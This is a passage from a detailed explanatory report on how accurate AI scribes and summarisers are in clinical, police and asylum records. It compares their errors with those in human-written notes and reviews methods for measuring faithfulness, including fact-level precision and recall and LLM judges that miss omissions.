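The evaluation also reports that 23% of users, probably six of the 26 survey respondents, were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. In a sample of cases, it found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse. That is weak evidence about the effect of bad summaries, since the specialists had already removed the ones they spotted. Officials using the tool every day might not have anyone to do that.

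The asylum tool has one advantage over an AI scribe whose recordings are gone: the full transcript stays on file. Home Office minister Alex Norris said in a written parliamentary answer, *Asylum* (April 2026), that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a case. However, the pilot's summaries gave no references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search for the passage it came from. Some of those interviewed said this left them with little time saved.

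### Which errors recur, and which do most harm

Wrong personal details turn up in almost every setting studied. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) tested a scribe with video and audio input on simulated medication histories. Only 46 of 2,160 items (2%) were wrong, but nine of those were dates of birth. Social workers found wrong names in care records, and the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested made up names when the real ones were inaudible. A patient's record system would fix many of these errors, and a reader who knows the person will often notice the rest.

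Scribes also got allergies and medicines wrong in several studies, and a record system helps less when the information is new. The video scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. In an outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen fabrications, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. That figure can't be compared with the rates above because it is the share of staff who had seen at least one fabrication.

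AI drafts also repeatedly attach statements to the wrong person. At Davis, a scribe listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. In the three-product audit, a grandmother's cancer was recorded as the mother's, which could change a doctor's estimate of the patient's own risk. The film dialogue in Utah is another example of this error.

The most common errors aren't always the most harmful. Omissions were the most frequent problem at Davis, but physicians gave a score of 4 or 5 to only 7 of the 64 they reported (11%), compared with 9 of 41 fabrications (22%). These numbers are small, and physicians could only rate the omissions they noticed. In the study by Fox and colleagues, the models that reviewed the errors rated only 2 of the 44 invented dates as highly important, compared with 13 of the 14 cases where an option became a prescription.

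Errors that report something planned, proposed or impossible as done deserve particular attention in a record that may become evidence. For example, if the note of a telephone call falsely says that the clinician examined a rash, and the rash turns out to be serious, that error could decide a negligence claim.

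## Are AI-drafted records worse than those people write?

An error rate for AI drafts does not show whether people would do better. People often write records from memory, and they leave out what they think doesn't matter. Police officers may note what seems relevant during an operation and write the report at the end of the shift, according to *Problems With Police Reports as Data Sources*. In the editorial *AI Scribes* (2026), Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out that burnout and mental overload already contribute to clinicians' errors, and that AI scribes may reduce some of them. On this view, AI notes should be compared with the notes busy people write at work rather than with perfect ones, so a scribe that made an error in a third of its notes could still be an improvement.

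### Human notes checked against recordings

In *How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020), actors posing as patients secretly recorded their visits to 36 physicians. The 105 notes contained 636 errors, about six per note, and 90% of the notes had at least one. The physicians left out 455 findings and documented 181 that never took place. In 21 cases the note justified a higher bill than the recording did, and in 4 cases a lower one.

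American payment rules may explain some of the invented findings. Since 1995, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has tied payment to what the note documents. Electronic record systems can also fill in standard text automatically. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, watched and recorded nine trainee emergency physicians treating 180 patients. The physicians thought the study was about how they used their time. In a typical note, they wrote that they had asked about symptoms in 14 body systems, such as the heart or the skin, but the recording supported five. Part of that gap comes from a stock phrase, "all other systems negative", which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14.

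The discrepancies in physical examinations are harder to explain innocently. Observers confirmed only 53% of the documented examinations that they could have seen. AI scribes that record an examination during a telephone call are therefore making a mistake that physicians also make. The figure was about the same with and without a human scribe, though the study was too small to establish whether scribes help.

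Notes on real patients have similar problems. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of 49 visits to clinics for US veterans, filmed with everyone's consent. Only 15 of the notes fully covered the medical issues the patient raised. Nearly half contained information that reviewers couldn't find in the transcript, though the clinician may have seen some of it without mentioning it. The researchers suspected that templates were part of the cause.

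Medical records left things out before AI began drafting them. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009) reviewed studies that compared medical records with observed or recorded visits. In one study, the records included a median of 60% of the things clinicians did, and in another, 83%. In a third, advice to stop smoking was recorded only 31% of the time. However, the records rarely included things clinicians had not done.

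There is less evidence from policing. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* compared witness statements written by police officers with what the witnesses had told them. Thirteen statements contained information that the witness had not given. The researchers suggest that an officer may have heard it elsewhere, for example from another witness, and misremembered the source. AI drafts also attribute statements to the wrong person, but having a human write the record does not guarantee that this error is avoided.

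### An AI audit of clinicians' notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, needed accurate notes to test error-detection software. They had an AI model compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the mock consultations they described. The notes came from two public collections, one British and one American, and researchers often treat these notes as correct. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understood or managed the patient's condition. The mean was 10.7 per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one. In one case, a clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note gave a bruise as a definite diagnosis.

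These counts are probably too high. A single model produced them by applying a strict standard, and it worked from lists of facts that were generally longer than the lists people wrote for similar consultations. The British reference notes are also meant to be brief, so some facts may reasonably have been left out. But missing facts account for only 310 of the 566 material discrepancies in the British notes and 185 of the 320 in the American ones. Excluding them all still leaves about 4.8 discrepancies per British note and 3.0 per American note. The clinicians' notes would look reliable only if most of those were false alarms.

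This 100% is not comparable with the 31.3% of AI notes that had errors in the same team's audit of three scribes. Both studies used these collections, but the clinicians' notes never went through the strict review used in the scribe audit. About 97% of the sampled AI notes had an error too under the more lenient instruction that Fox and colleagues also tried.

### Studies that scored both

A fair comparison needs AI-drafted and human-written notes of the same visits, and reviewers who don't know which are which. Several studies have come close to this. Most used versions of the PDQI-9, a questionnaire on which reviewers rate qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation from 1 to 5.

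The least favourable result for AI comes from the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA). UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which Ashok Reddy and colleagues had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, write notes from recordings of five standard primary care cases. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The table below gives the scores for three of the cases, as reported by The Hospitalist and in epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

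*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) found a much closer result in 97 real outpatient visits. It compared notes from Suki, a commercial scribe, with notes by specialist physicians who had not been at the visits and worked from recordings and transcripts. Reviewers flagged fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, but they preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's 39%. All the researchers had commercial ties to Suki, but the finding about fabrications is more believable because it goes against the company's interest.

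AI notes scored higher on average than clinicians' notes in two small studies where the clinicians also had to see patients. In *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026) had Australian GPs see actors in four simulated consultations and type their own notes while four AI scribes listened. The GPs' notes had the lowest average score, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. In the outpatient trial in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers scored 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI notes scored higher overall but slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 against 4.83 out of 5.

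| How people wrote their notes | Human score | AI score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a recording (VHA, back pain) | 43.8 | 20.3 | 50 |
| From a recording (VHA, chest pain) | 42.2 | 34.8 | 50 |
| From a recording (VHA, heart failure) | 38.4 | 32.8 | 50 |
| From a recording and transcript, real visits | 4.25 | 4.20 | 5 |
| While seeing an actor as the patient | 38 | 40 to 45 | 50 |
| As part of ordinary outpatient work | 34.6 | 37.1 | 40 |

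### Why the results differ

The people who wrote from recordings had only the note to write, while the GPs and outpatient clinicians were also conducting the visits they wrote up. This probably explains much of why people did better in the first four rows and worse in the last two. The VHA study shows that AI scribes don't match an attentive clinician with a recording, but few patients get a note written that way.

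Poor audio also hurt the AI scribes in the VHA study. The gap between their notes and people's was wider in a case with background noise and in another where people spoke through masks. The AI score is also an average over 11 products, some of which may have been much worse than others, and the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting results for particular vendors. According to HealthDay, the AI notes trailed people's notes most on thoroughness (1.23 points), organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03). Noise can explain misheard words, but poor organisation suggests that the software also had trouble summarising.

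The study by Palm and colleagues looks contradictory because its measures assess different qualities. The AI notes scored 0.43 points higher on thoroughness and 0.18 higher on organisation, but 0.67 lower on succinctness and 0.15 lower on accuracy. Reviewers recorded fabrications separately, as present or absent, so an invented symptom might lower a note's accuracy score by only a fraction of a point. A reader can reasonably prefer a full, well-organised note and still object to one sentence in it. A lawsuit may be about that one sentence, so the fabrication rate is more relevant there than the preference.

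Personal style matters too. In each specialty, a single physician wrote all the human notes. One reviewer in obstetrics and gynaecology preferred the physician's note in 88% of cases, while one in general medicine did so in only 10%.

The 20% rate for physicians needs explaining, since they had the recordings. Fox and colleagues remark that when a standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, the result reflects the standard as much as the product. The Australian study gives examples of what such a standard can flag. One GP said "let's get some blood tests done" and wrote down the particular tests. Another note recorded a high body mass index when the conversation had mentioned only the patient's weight. Raters counted these as hallucinations because the transcript didn't support them, but the GP knew which tests they meant to order, while a scribe that added the same tests would have been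 guessing.

The best test would compare finished notes from ordinary work, after clinicians had corrected the AI's drafts. The VHA study did not do this. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Morey and colleagues that compared an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. Note quality was similar for adults but lower with the AI for children. Physicians also typed more of the note themselves when they used the AI, so some of the quality may have come from their own work.

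Together, these studies give some reason to expect AI-drafted medical notes to be more thorough than the notes clinicians write at work, but to contain more fabrications. They don't show that the AI-drafted notes are worse overall. There seems to be no comparable study of police reports or social work records, and the medical results may not apply to those records, because audio from an arrest is likely to be much worse than audio from a clinic.

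### Would equal error rates mean equal reliability?

Even if an AI scribe and a group of clinicians made the same number of errors per note, their records could still deserve different levels of trust.

One reason is that the same software drafts thousands of records. Suppose two clinicians write separate notes about a patient, and each has a 1% chance of recording a particular false allergy. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both notes contain it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so two notes that agree are strong evidence. If one AI scribe with the same 1% error rate drafts both notes, and any error in the first is repeated in the second, the chance is 1 in 100 and the second note adds no evidence. Real cases will fall between these extremes. Using a different product for the second note may not fix this, as two of the three scribes in the audit recorded the same abandoned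 thumb splint.

Human errors aren't independent either. All nine emergency physicians over-documented in much the same way at both hospitals where they worked, and payment rules give every American clinician a similar reason to do so. A vendor that learns of a repeated error in its AI tool can correct it for every customer at once, which is much faster than getting thousands of clinicians to change a habit. But a bad update can spread a new error just as fast.

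AI and human errors can also differ in how easy they are to notice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes some absurd errors by an AI scribe, which turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. A clinician who reads the draft will catch errors like these, but not always the plausible ones. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI and nursing at Columbia University, told The Hospitalist that AI tools tend to fill gaps with plausible language, which can hide omissions. A hurried clinician may instead leave a section blank or write only a few words, but the next reader can see that something is missing.

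Physicians and AI scribes may also make errors in different parts of the record. When patients came to the emergency department with abdominal or urinary complaints, Berdahl and colleagues found no support for 3 of the 55 recorded examinations of that part of the body and 27 of the 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The physicians were mostly inventing examinations that had little to do with the problem. One of the AI scribes, by contrast, invented an examination of the rash that the patient had called about. No study has compared the two patterns directly, but counting these errors as equal would hide a difference that matters to the patient.

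Coiera and Fraile-Navarro add that clinicians work out what they think partly by writing the note. If the software writes it, the clinician may think less about the case and be less able to explain the note when a lawyer asks about it two years later.

The right baseline depends on the decision being made. A clinic considering an AI scribe should compare it with the notes its own staff write on a busy day, and a good product may well be an improvement on those. Knowing that physicians' own notes average six errors does little to help a court decide whether a particular patient reported an aspirin allergy.

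## How should the faithfulness of a summary be measured?

Error rates for AI scribes vary so much partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure them. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of how researchers test such tools, found no study that used an established, published validation framework. Word error rate doesn't work for summaries. The alternatives all compare a note with a reference, such as another summary, the transcript, a list of facts or a reader's own idea of a good note, and the errors a method can find depend heavily on which reference it uses.

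### Comparing one text with another

The simplest method counts how many words, or short runs of words, a note shares with a reference summary written by a person. Suppose the reference reads "patient has no known drug allergies" and the AI scribe writes "patient has known drug allergies". The scribe's note contains five of the reference's six words and adds no others, so it gets an excellent score despite a dangerous mistake. "NKDA", a standard abbreviation for no known drug allergies, would be correct but score zero. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) explains that these scores often correlate only weakly with human judgement because a few words carry most of the information and the method treats synonyms as different.

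BERTScore, a newer measure, compares numerical representations of what words mean, so it can match "breathless" with "short of breath". It has outperformed word overlap in many studies, according to Malin and colleagues. But it still measures similarity, and the two allergy sentences are very similar. Both methods also depend on the reference being right. Clinicians' own notes often disagree with the transcript. If the clinician who wrote the reference forgot the allergy, a scribe that recorded it would score lower.

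An entailment model takes a passage and a sentence, and estimates whether the passage supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. It can check a summary directly against the transcript, so it needs no reference summary. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes software that gives each sentence of a draft clinical summary a support score between 0 and 1, and rewrites the sentences with weak support. A check like this could catch the invented aspirin allergy, because nothing in the transcript supports it.

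Entailment models have more trouble with conversations than with articles. Developers often give these models short pieces of text because the models were trained on pairs of sentences. But if a doctor asks "Any allergies?" and the patient says "Penicillin", neither line alone supports the statement that the patient is allergic to penicillin. A doctor may also propose a splint in one piece and change their mind in the next. And because the method checks only the sentences in the note, it misses any fact that the note left out.

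Question-and-answer checks also judge the summary against its source. A program writes questions based on the summary, answers them from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. For the splint note, it might ask what the clinician put on the patient's arm, and get "a thumb spica" from the note and "a brace" from the transcript. This is a natural way to check names, doses and dates, if the program asks about them. Questions based on the note can't reveal an omission, because the program won't ask about an allergy the note doesn't mention. Basing the questions on the transcript fixes that, but then someone has to decide which parts of the conversation are worth asking about.

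### Precision and recall

Another approach splits the text into single facts and checks each one. "The patient takes ibuprofen twice a day for knee pain" contains a drug, a frequency and a reason, and any of the three could be wrong. Splitting the note and checking its statements against the transcript gives the note's precision. Splitting the transcript and looking for its facts in the note gives the recall:

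precision = supported statements in the note / all statements in the note

recall = facts from the transcript that the note contains / all facts on the list

Suppose a transcript establishes ten facts and a note makes nine statements. Eight of the statements each match a different fact, and the ninth is invented. The note's precision is 8/9, or about 89%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. The fabrication lowers precision, and the two omissions lower recall. A clinic that measured only precision could improve its score by buying a scribe that wrote very little.

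Suppose one of the two missing facts is a penicillin allergy and the other is that the patient sleeps well. A second note includes the allergy but leaves out the patient's sleep and job. Both notes have a recall of 80%, but only the first could lead to a dangerous prescription. If the allergy counts for ten points and every other fact for one, the first note gets 8 of 19 points (42%) and the second gets 17 of 19 (89%).

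Choosing the weights takes judgement, however. If the allergy counts for three points instead of ten, the scores become 67% and 83%, which are much closer. A long list of minor facts can also reduce the effect of a missing critical fact on the score, whatever its weight, just as a long document can hide a critical error in a transcriptionist's score. It is therefore simpler to fail every note that lacks a critical fact, and the same rule needs to apply to notes that invent one.

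People or models then have to agree on what is critical. In their study of LLM judges, Fox and colleagues found that two leading models grading the same details using their own judgment agreed barely more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models that followed a written rubric reached 0.66, although the models and the set of details were also different. Two clinicians later used the rubric to grade 32 findings between them. They matched the existing grade on 25 and were within one grade on the rest.

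Recall is scored against the list of facts, so the length of the list affects the score. If a more thorough reader added six trivial details that the note omits to the list of ten, the same note would contain 8 of 16 facts, and its recall would fall from 80% to 50%. Fox and colleagues tested their extraction software on consultations whose authors had listed the facts, and it recovered 646 of 650. But its lists tended to be longer than the authors' own, even after it excluded facts it classified as mere context.

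A summary's measured precision depends on whether the checker may use outside knowledge. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared summaries by people and by five recent language models, using four methods that split text into claims. They checked the claims against outside sources as well as the original document, because people often add true background that the document doesn't contain, and a source-only check would count it as made up. Using outside sources is fair for an article explaining science to the public, but it would be a mistake for a record. A reference book can confirm that ibuprofen may irritate the stomach, but not that the doctor warned this patient. A note that invents the warning could mislead a court even though it is medically correct.

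### What splitting can lose

A fact check depends on its list of facts, and splitting a sentence into separate facts can remove important information, such as who made a claim. For example, "A neighbour said the man had a knife" may become "the man had a knife". A police report that presents the knife as the officer's own observation will then pass the check.

A retraction causes a different problem. If the fact list includes "the clinician suggested a thumb spica", the checker can find a supporting quotation without reading on to where the clinician changed the plan. The list therefore needs an entry for the final decision.

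Hedges often disappear too. The evaluation prompt that Fox and colleagues use in their product contains an invented example in which a patient describes having chest pain for "Maybe a year?" and the doctor orders heart tests. In the note, this becomes a 12-month history of stable angina. A checker that split the note into "chest pain", "about a year" and "heart problem suspected" could find some support for each part. But the doctor ordered the tests to find out whether the patient had a heart problem, and the note already contains a diagnosis.

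Sometimes only the heading is wrong. If a patient says over the phone that their ankle isn't swollen, and the note lists "no swelling" under "Examination", the words match the transcript. To catch the error, the checker has to read the heading and know that the clinician couldn't see the ankle.

One remedy is to record with each fact who said it, how sure they were, whether they saw it or heard about it, and whether it was planned, done or withdrawn. The entry for the splint would then read something like "clinician, proposed, withdrawn, replaced by brace". The fact sheets that Fox and colleagues built do some of this by preserving ambiguity in the transcript. They also list wrong claims that a scribe could plausibly make about that conversation, which a checker could look for directly.

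Professional shorthand is harder to classify. If a doctor says "heart sounds clear", the note may say "no murmurs, gallops, or rubs", and the same prompt tells the judge to treat this as normal clinical writing. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper by a clinical documentation vendor, warns that a judge without such guidance will label legitimate medical inferences as hallucinations. Accepting these inferences is reasonable for routine quality checks, but in a lawsuit about a missed heart murmur, the patient's lawyer would want to know that the doctor never mentioned murmurs. Counting inferences separately from supported and invented statements would keep that information.

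### Can a language model judge the note?

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to compare a record with its source and flag problems. It is attractive because it can process ordinary language, needs no reference summary and costs as little as half a cent per note. To test whether such judges detect omissions, Fox and colleagues needed notes with exactly one known error each.

The researchers started with a list of facts from each transcript and used the list to correct the clinician's note until the note was complete. They then paired the corrected note with a copy containing one error. Of the 500 pairs, 298 had a copy that lacked a fact, and 202 had a copy with an added or altered fact. They tested the judges on 495 pairs, leaving out five from consultations they had used to develop a prompt.

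Removing a fact from the clinical notes was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks.

The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices:

- The prompt asked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing.
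- The judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- The researchers asked once, or asked eight times and combined the answers.

The first test measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below its correct version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission, even with a complete note available for comparison.

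A clinic doesn't have a correct version of each note to compare it with, so the second test was whether a judge could flag a faulty note without one. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could easily be chance. The yes/no designs that asked about missing information flagged about 40% of notes with omissions, but also about 32% of complete ones.

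Fox and colleagues think the cause is that an omission leaves the judge model no text to check. The model can compare an invented allergy in a note with the transcript, but to catch a missing allergy, it first has to work out that the allergy should be there. They cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine in which language models were also much worse at finding deletions than insertions, even when given both versions of the document.

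The obvious fixes didn't help much. Instructing the judge from the company's own product to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26% without adding false alarms, but it already wrongly flagged 12% of complete notes. Software that automatically rewrote and tested prompts produced gains that disappeared on new consultations. Giving a judge more room to reason raised its paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also got better at finding added errors, so the gap between the two remained.

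### Turning omissions into a checklist

What did help was to stop asking the open question of whether anything was missing. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that works in four steps:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second stage drops unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact.
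4. The software flags the note if a critical fact is missing.

They also found a single prompt that does something similar. Automatic prompt-writing software produced it, and it tells the model to list the facts and then check them one by one. It worked well only when the model had enough room to reason. The researchers ran it three times on each note and took the majority result. The table compares both methods with ordinary judges.

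| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-question judge giving a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best open-question judge answering yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Fact-list pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The pipeline found 39.7% of critical omissions, and the single prompt found 58.9%. The pipeline costs about 45 cents per note, roughly ten times as much as the single prompt, but it identifies the missing fact. The single prompt gives only a score below 10, so someone still has to search the note for the problem.

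The results support failing a note for a single critical omission instead of averaging over all facts. The pipeline checked about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact barely changed the average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a subset of the pairs, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of notes with omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. A simpler method that listed about 62 facts and failed a note if any were missing flagged nearly every complete note, because even good notes leave some facts out.

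A fact list that starts from the transcript can miss invented facts, which is the opposite weakness to an ordinary judge's. Adding an invented allergy to a note, for example, doesn't remove any of the facts on the list, so the pipeline's score barely changes. Its paired discrimination on added or altered facts was only 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the single prompt. Fox and colleagues recommend running a separate faithfulness judge alongside the pipeline.

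Both methods failed when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere. In 57 pairs, the main statement was gone but a full restatement remained, usually under another heading. The pipeline flagged none of these notes and the single prompt flagged four. A hurried reader can easily overlook a finding that is missing from the examination section and appears only in the assessment, though leaving such notes unflagged is arguably correct because they still contain the fact. Checking each section separately might help, but nobody has tested this on these notes.

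The methods also performed differently on notes from real products. Fox and colleagues ran them on 261 notes from their audit of three AI scribes, of which 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified error. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with omissions and 22% of those with no verified error. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes with omissions and 5% of those with no verified error. A clinic would therefore need to set the threshold using its own notes rather than rely on a vendor's published figure.

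The remedy warrants caution because the researchers sell evaluation tools and the pipeline finds errors in much the same way as the researchers created them. They partly answer the second concern with the 62-fact method, which used different prompts and ranked the pairs about as well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But that physician co-wrote the paper, and no independent clinician has confirmed that the omissions in the test are ones a good note must avoid.

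The main results also come from one family of judge models. When one ordinary design used a Gemini model instead, it flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and 2% of complete notes, much better than with the original model. It was still far better at finding added errors than missing facts. Newer models may narrow the gap further, so the exact figures will probably become outdated sooner than the reason for checking facts one by one.

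### Do other studies agree?

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a different task. It asked three models to identify medical chatbot answers that left out something important, and compared the results with clinicians' judgements. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all the answers, so the models would have saved them almost no work. Adding examples to the prompt made the models flag more answers but did not make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

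When the judge and the clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Comparing only their verdicts would have counted this case as agreement. However, this task is harder than checking a visit note, because no transcript establishes what the answer should contain.

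Some evidence is more favourable to LLM judges. *LLM Judges Align with Clinicians on Clinical Summaries* describes a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues in which an LLM judge agreed with physician reviewers about as well as the physicians agreed with each other, in less time and at lower cost. Liu and colleagues also found that LLM judges and human raters mostly agreed that people's summaries were more informative and faithful, while the models' were at least as fluent. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the omission experiment, because an LLM judge can correctly rate one summary as better overall than another and still miss the omission of a single allergy.

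But LLM judges are also inconsistent at finding errors that are present. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, reports that they detect hallucinations in clinical summaries unreliably and sometimes match experts' assessments less well than BERTScore does. Fox and colleagues' best design scored lower on errors that physicians had labelled in a separate collection (0.83) than on errors the team had created (0.94). The review also warns that a judge may share blind spots with a writer from the same model family. If both models assume that patients with a certain condition take a certain drug, the judge may accept the drug when the writer invents it. A judge from another company should reduce this risk, but models from different companies can still make the same mistake.

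### How reliable are human ratings?

Researchers usually treat human judgement as the standard that automatic methods have to match. Human raters can notice things that software misses, but they don't always agree, especially when they rate a whole note on a scale.

In *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017) had doctors and nurses at a Melbourne emergency department use the PDQI-9 to score notes written with and without human scribes. Two people rated each note out of 45, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.07. One note got 18 points from one rater and 41 from the other. All nine raters then scored the same four notes, which the researchers had picked as good and poor examples, and their scores did not distinguish the good notes from the poor ones.

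The rating conditions partly explain this. Walker and colleagues had not trained the raters, who spent only two to four minutes on each note and had no recording to check it against. One rater gave every note 4 out of 5 for accuracy because there was no way to tell. When researchers developed the scale, raters took 7 to 10 minutes and could see the patient's full history. The 0.07 figure shows that people can fill in an accuracy score without knowing whether the note is accurate, but it doesn't show that the scale always fails.

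More recent studies of AI summaries give mixed results, partly because they use different statistics:

- In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, pairs of raters gave exactly the same score 62% of the time, but the average kappa was only 0.19. If most scores are high, two raters will often match by chance, and kappa corrects for that.
- *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) tested a scale designed for summaries by language models. Its five raters scored 0.87 on one measure of agreement and 0.58 on another.
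- Palm and colleagues reported high agreement on every quality in three of five specialties. Their statistic compares the spread of the raters' scores with the spread that random scoring would produce, so raters can do well on it even if they give every note the same high mark.

In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026) had reviewers listen to the full recordings, which removes the main weakness of the Melbourne study. The notes averaged 4.87 out of 5 on "free from hallucination", with so little variation that the scores are of little use for identifying bad notes. The researchers measured disagreement as the average gap between two reviewers' scores, which will be small whenever nearly every note gets close to full marks.

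Rating scales are better suited to qualities such as organisation and clarity, which don't have a single right answer. To find out whether a scribe invented an allergy, it is more useful to have a reviewer mark the sentence in the note and the relevant part of the recording. Someone else can then check that judgement, which isn't possible with a score of 4 out of 5.

### When the answer key is disputed

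Even a simple label such as "faithful" or "unfaithful" can be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two collections of news summaries that researchers use to test error detection. They had two language models check the summaries, and two people review the cases where the models and the original human label didn't all agree. When the models agreed with each other but not with the label, the final decision matched the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other.

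This probably exaggerates how often the original labels were wrong. The reviewers were two of the authors, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have persuaded them. When they disagreed, the models' answers also counted as votes. But when a model points to a specific unsupported phrase, a person can check it, and some of the original annotators had evidently missed such phrases.

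The rule for combining experts' opinions also affects whether a summary counts as faithful. In one collection, all three experts had to give the summary 5 out of 5 for consistency. In the other, each sentence needed approval from two of three experts. A summary with one debatable sentence could therefore count as unfaithful under the first rule and faithful under the second, even if the experts' opinions were the same.

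Clinicians disagree about medical notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten outside clinicians decided whether the errors flagged by an automated judge were real. Agreement among the clinicians was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and agreement between them and the judge was about the same. If a test set records only the majority's answer, a detector that gives the same answer as a reasonable minority will appear wrong. Keeping each reviewer's answer and the passage they relied on would let later readers distinguish a clear error, such as the wrong drug, from a dispute over interpretation, such as whether "heart sounds clear" covers murmurs.

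## What must a published error rate say?

A vendor that reports only one percentage leaves out all these choices about measurement. A judge who asks about an AI scribe's known error rate, or a clinic comparing two products, may hear only "1.5%". That figure could describe a product that makes errors in a third of its notes, or in one note out of 67.

### From sentences to notes

The fabrication rate that Asgari and colleagues reported, 1.47% of sentences, works out at about 26% of notes if each note has 20 sentences. The result depends on the length of the note. If each sentence has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then:

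share of notes with an error = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1.47% of sentences contain a fabrication, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains none is 0.9853³⁰, or about 64%, so about 36% of such notes contain at least one. At the same rate, the figure would be 14% for 10-sentence notes and 52% for 50-sentence notes. A scribe that writes long notes can therefore look worse per note than a rival that is equally reliable per sentence.

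Errors probably aren't independent, because a noisy room or one misheard answer can spoil several sentences in the same note. If a scribe writes 1,000 notes of 30 sentences each and fabricates 1.47% of the sentences, the notes contain 441 fabrications. If these were scattered at random, about 359 notes would be affected, since some would contain two or more by chance. If each affected note contained three, only 147 notes, or 15%, would be affected. Clustering lowers the share of notes affected but puts more fabrications in each affected note.

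Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes shows some clustering of errors. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained errors. If errors were scattered at random, the 265 distinct errors in their lowest estimate would have affected about 37% of the notes, and the 529 in their highest estimate would have affected about 61%.

Omissions need a different denominator, because a missing fact isn't in any sentence of the note. Asgari and colleagues reported omissions as a share of the transcript's sentences, 3.45%. Adding that to 1.47% would be meaningless, since a transcript is usually much longer than the note. For a visit with 200 transcript sentences, 3.45% comes to about seven omissions. Fox and colleagues cite other audits that found errors in 26.3% of "note elements", or 23.6 errors per case. Comparing those figures with a rate per note requires knowing how many elements a note has and how the errors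 cluster.

### How strict was the reviewer?

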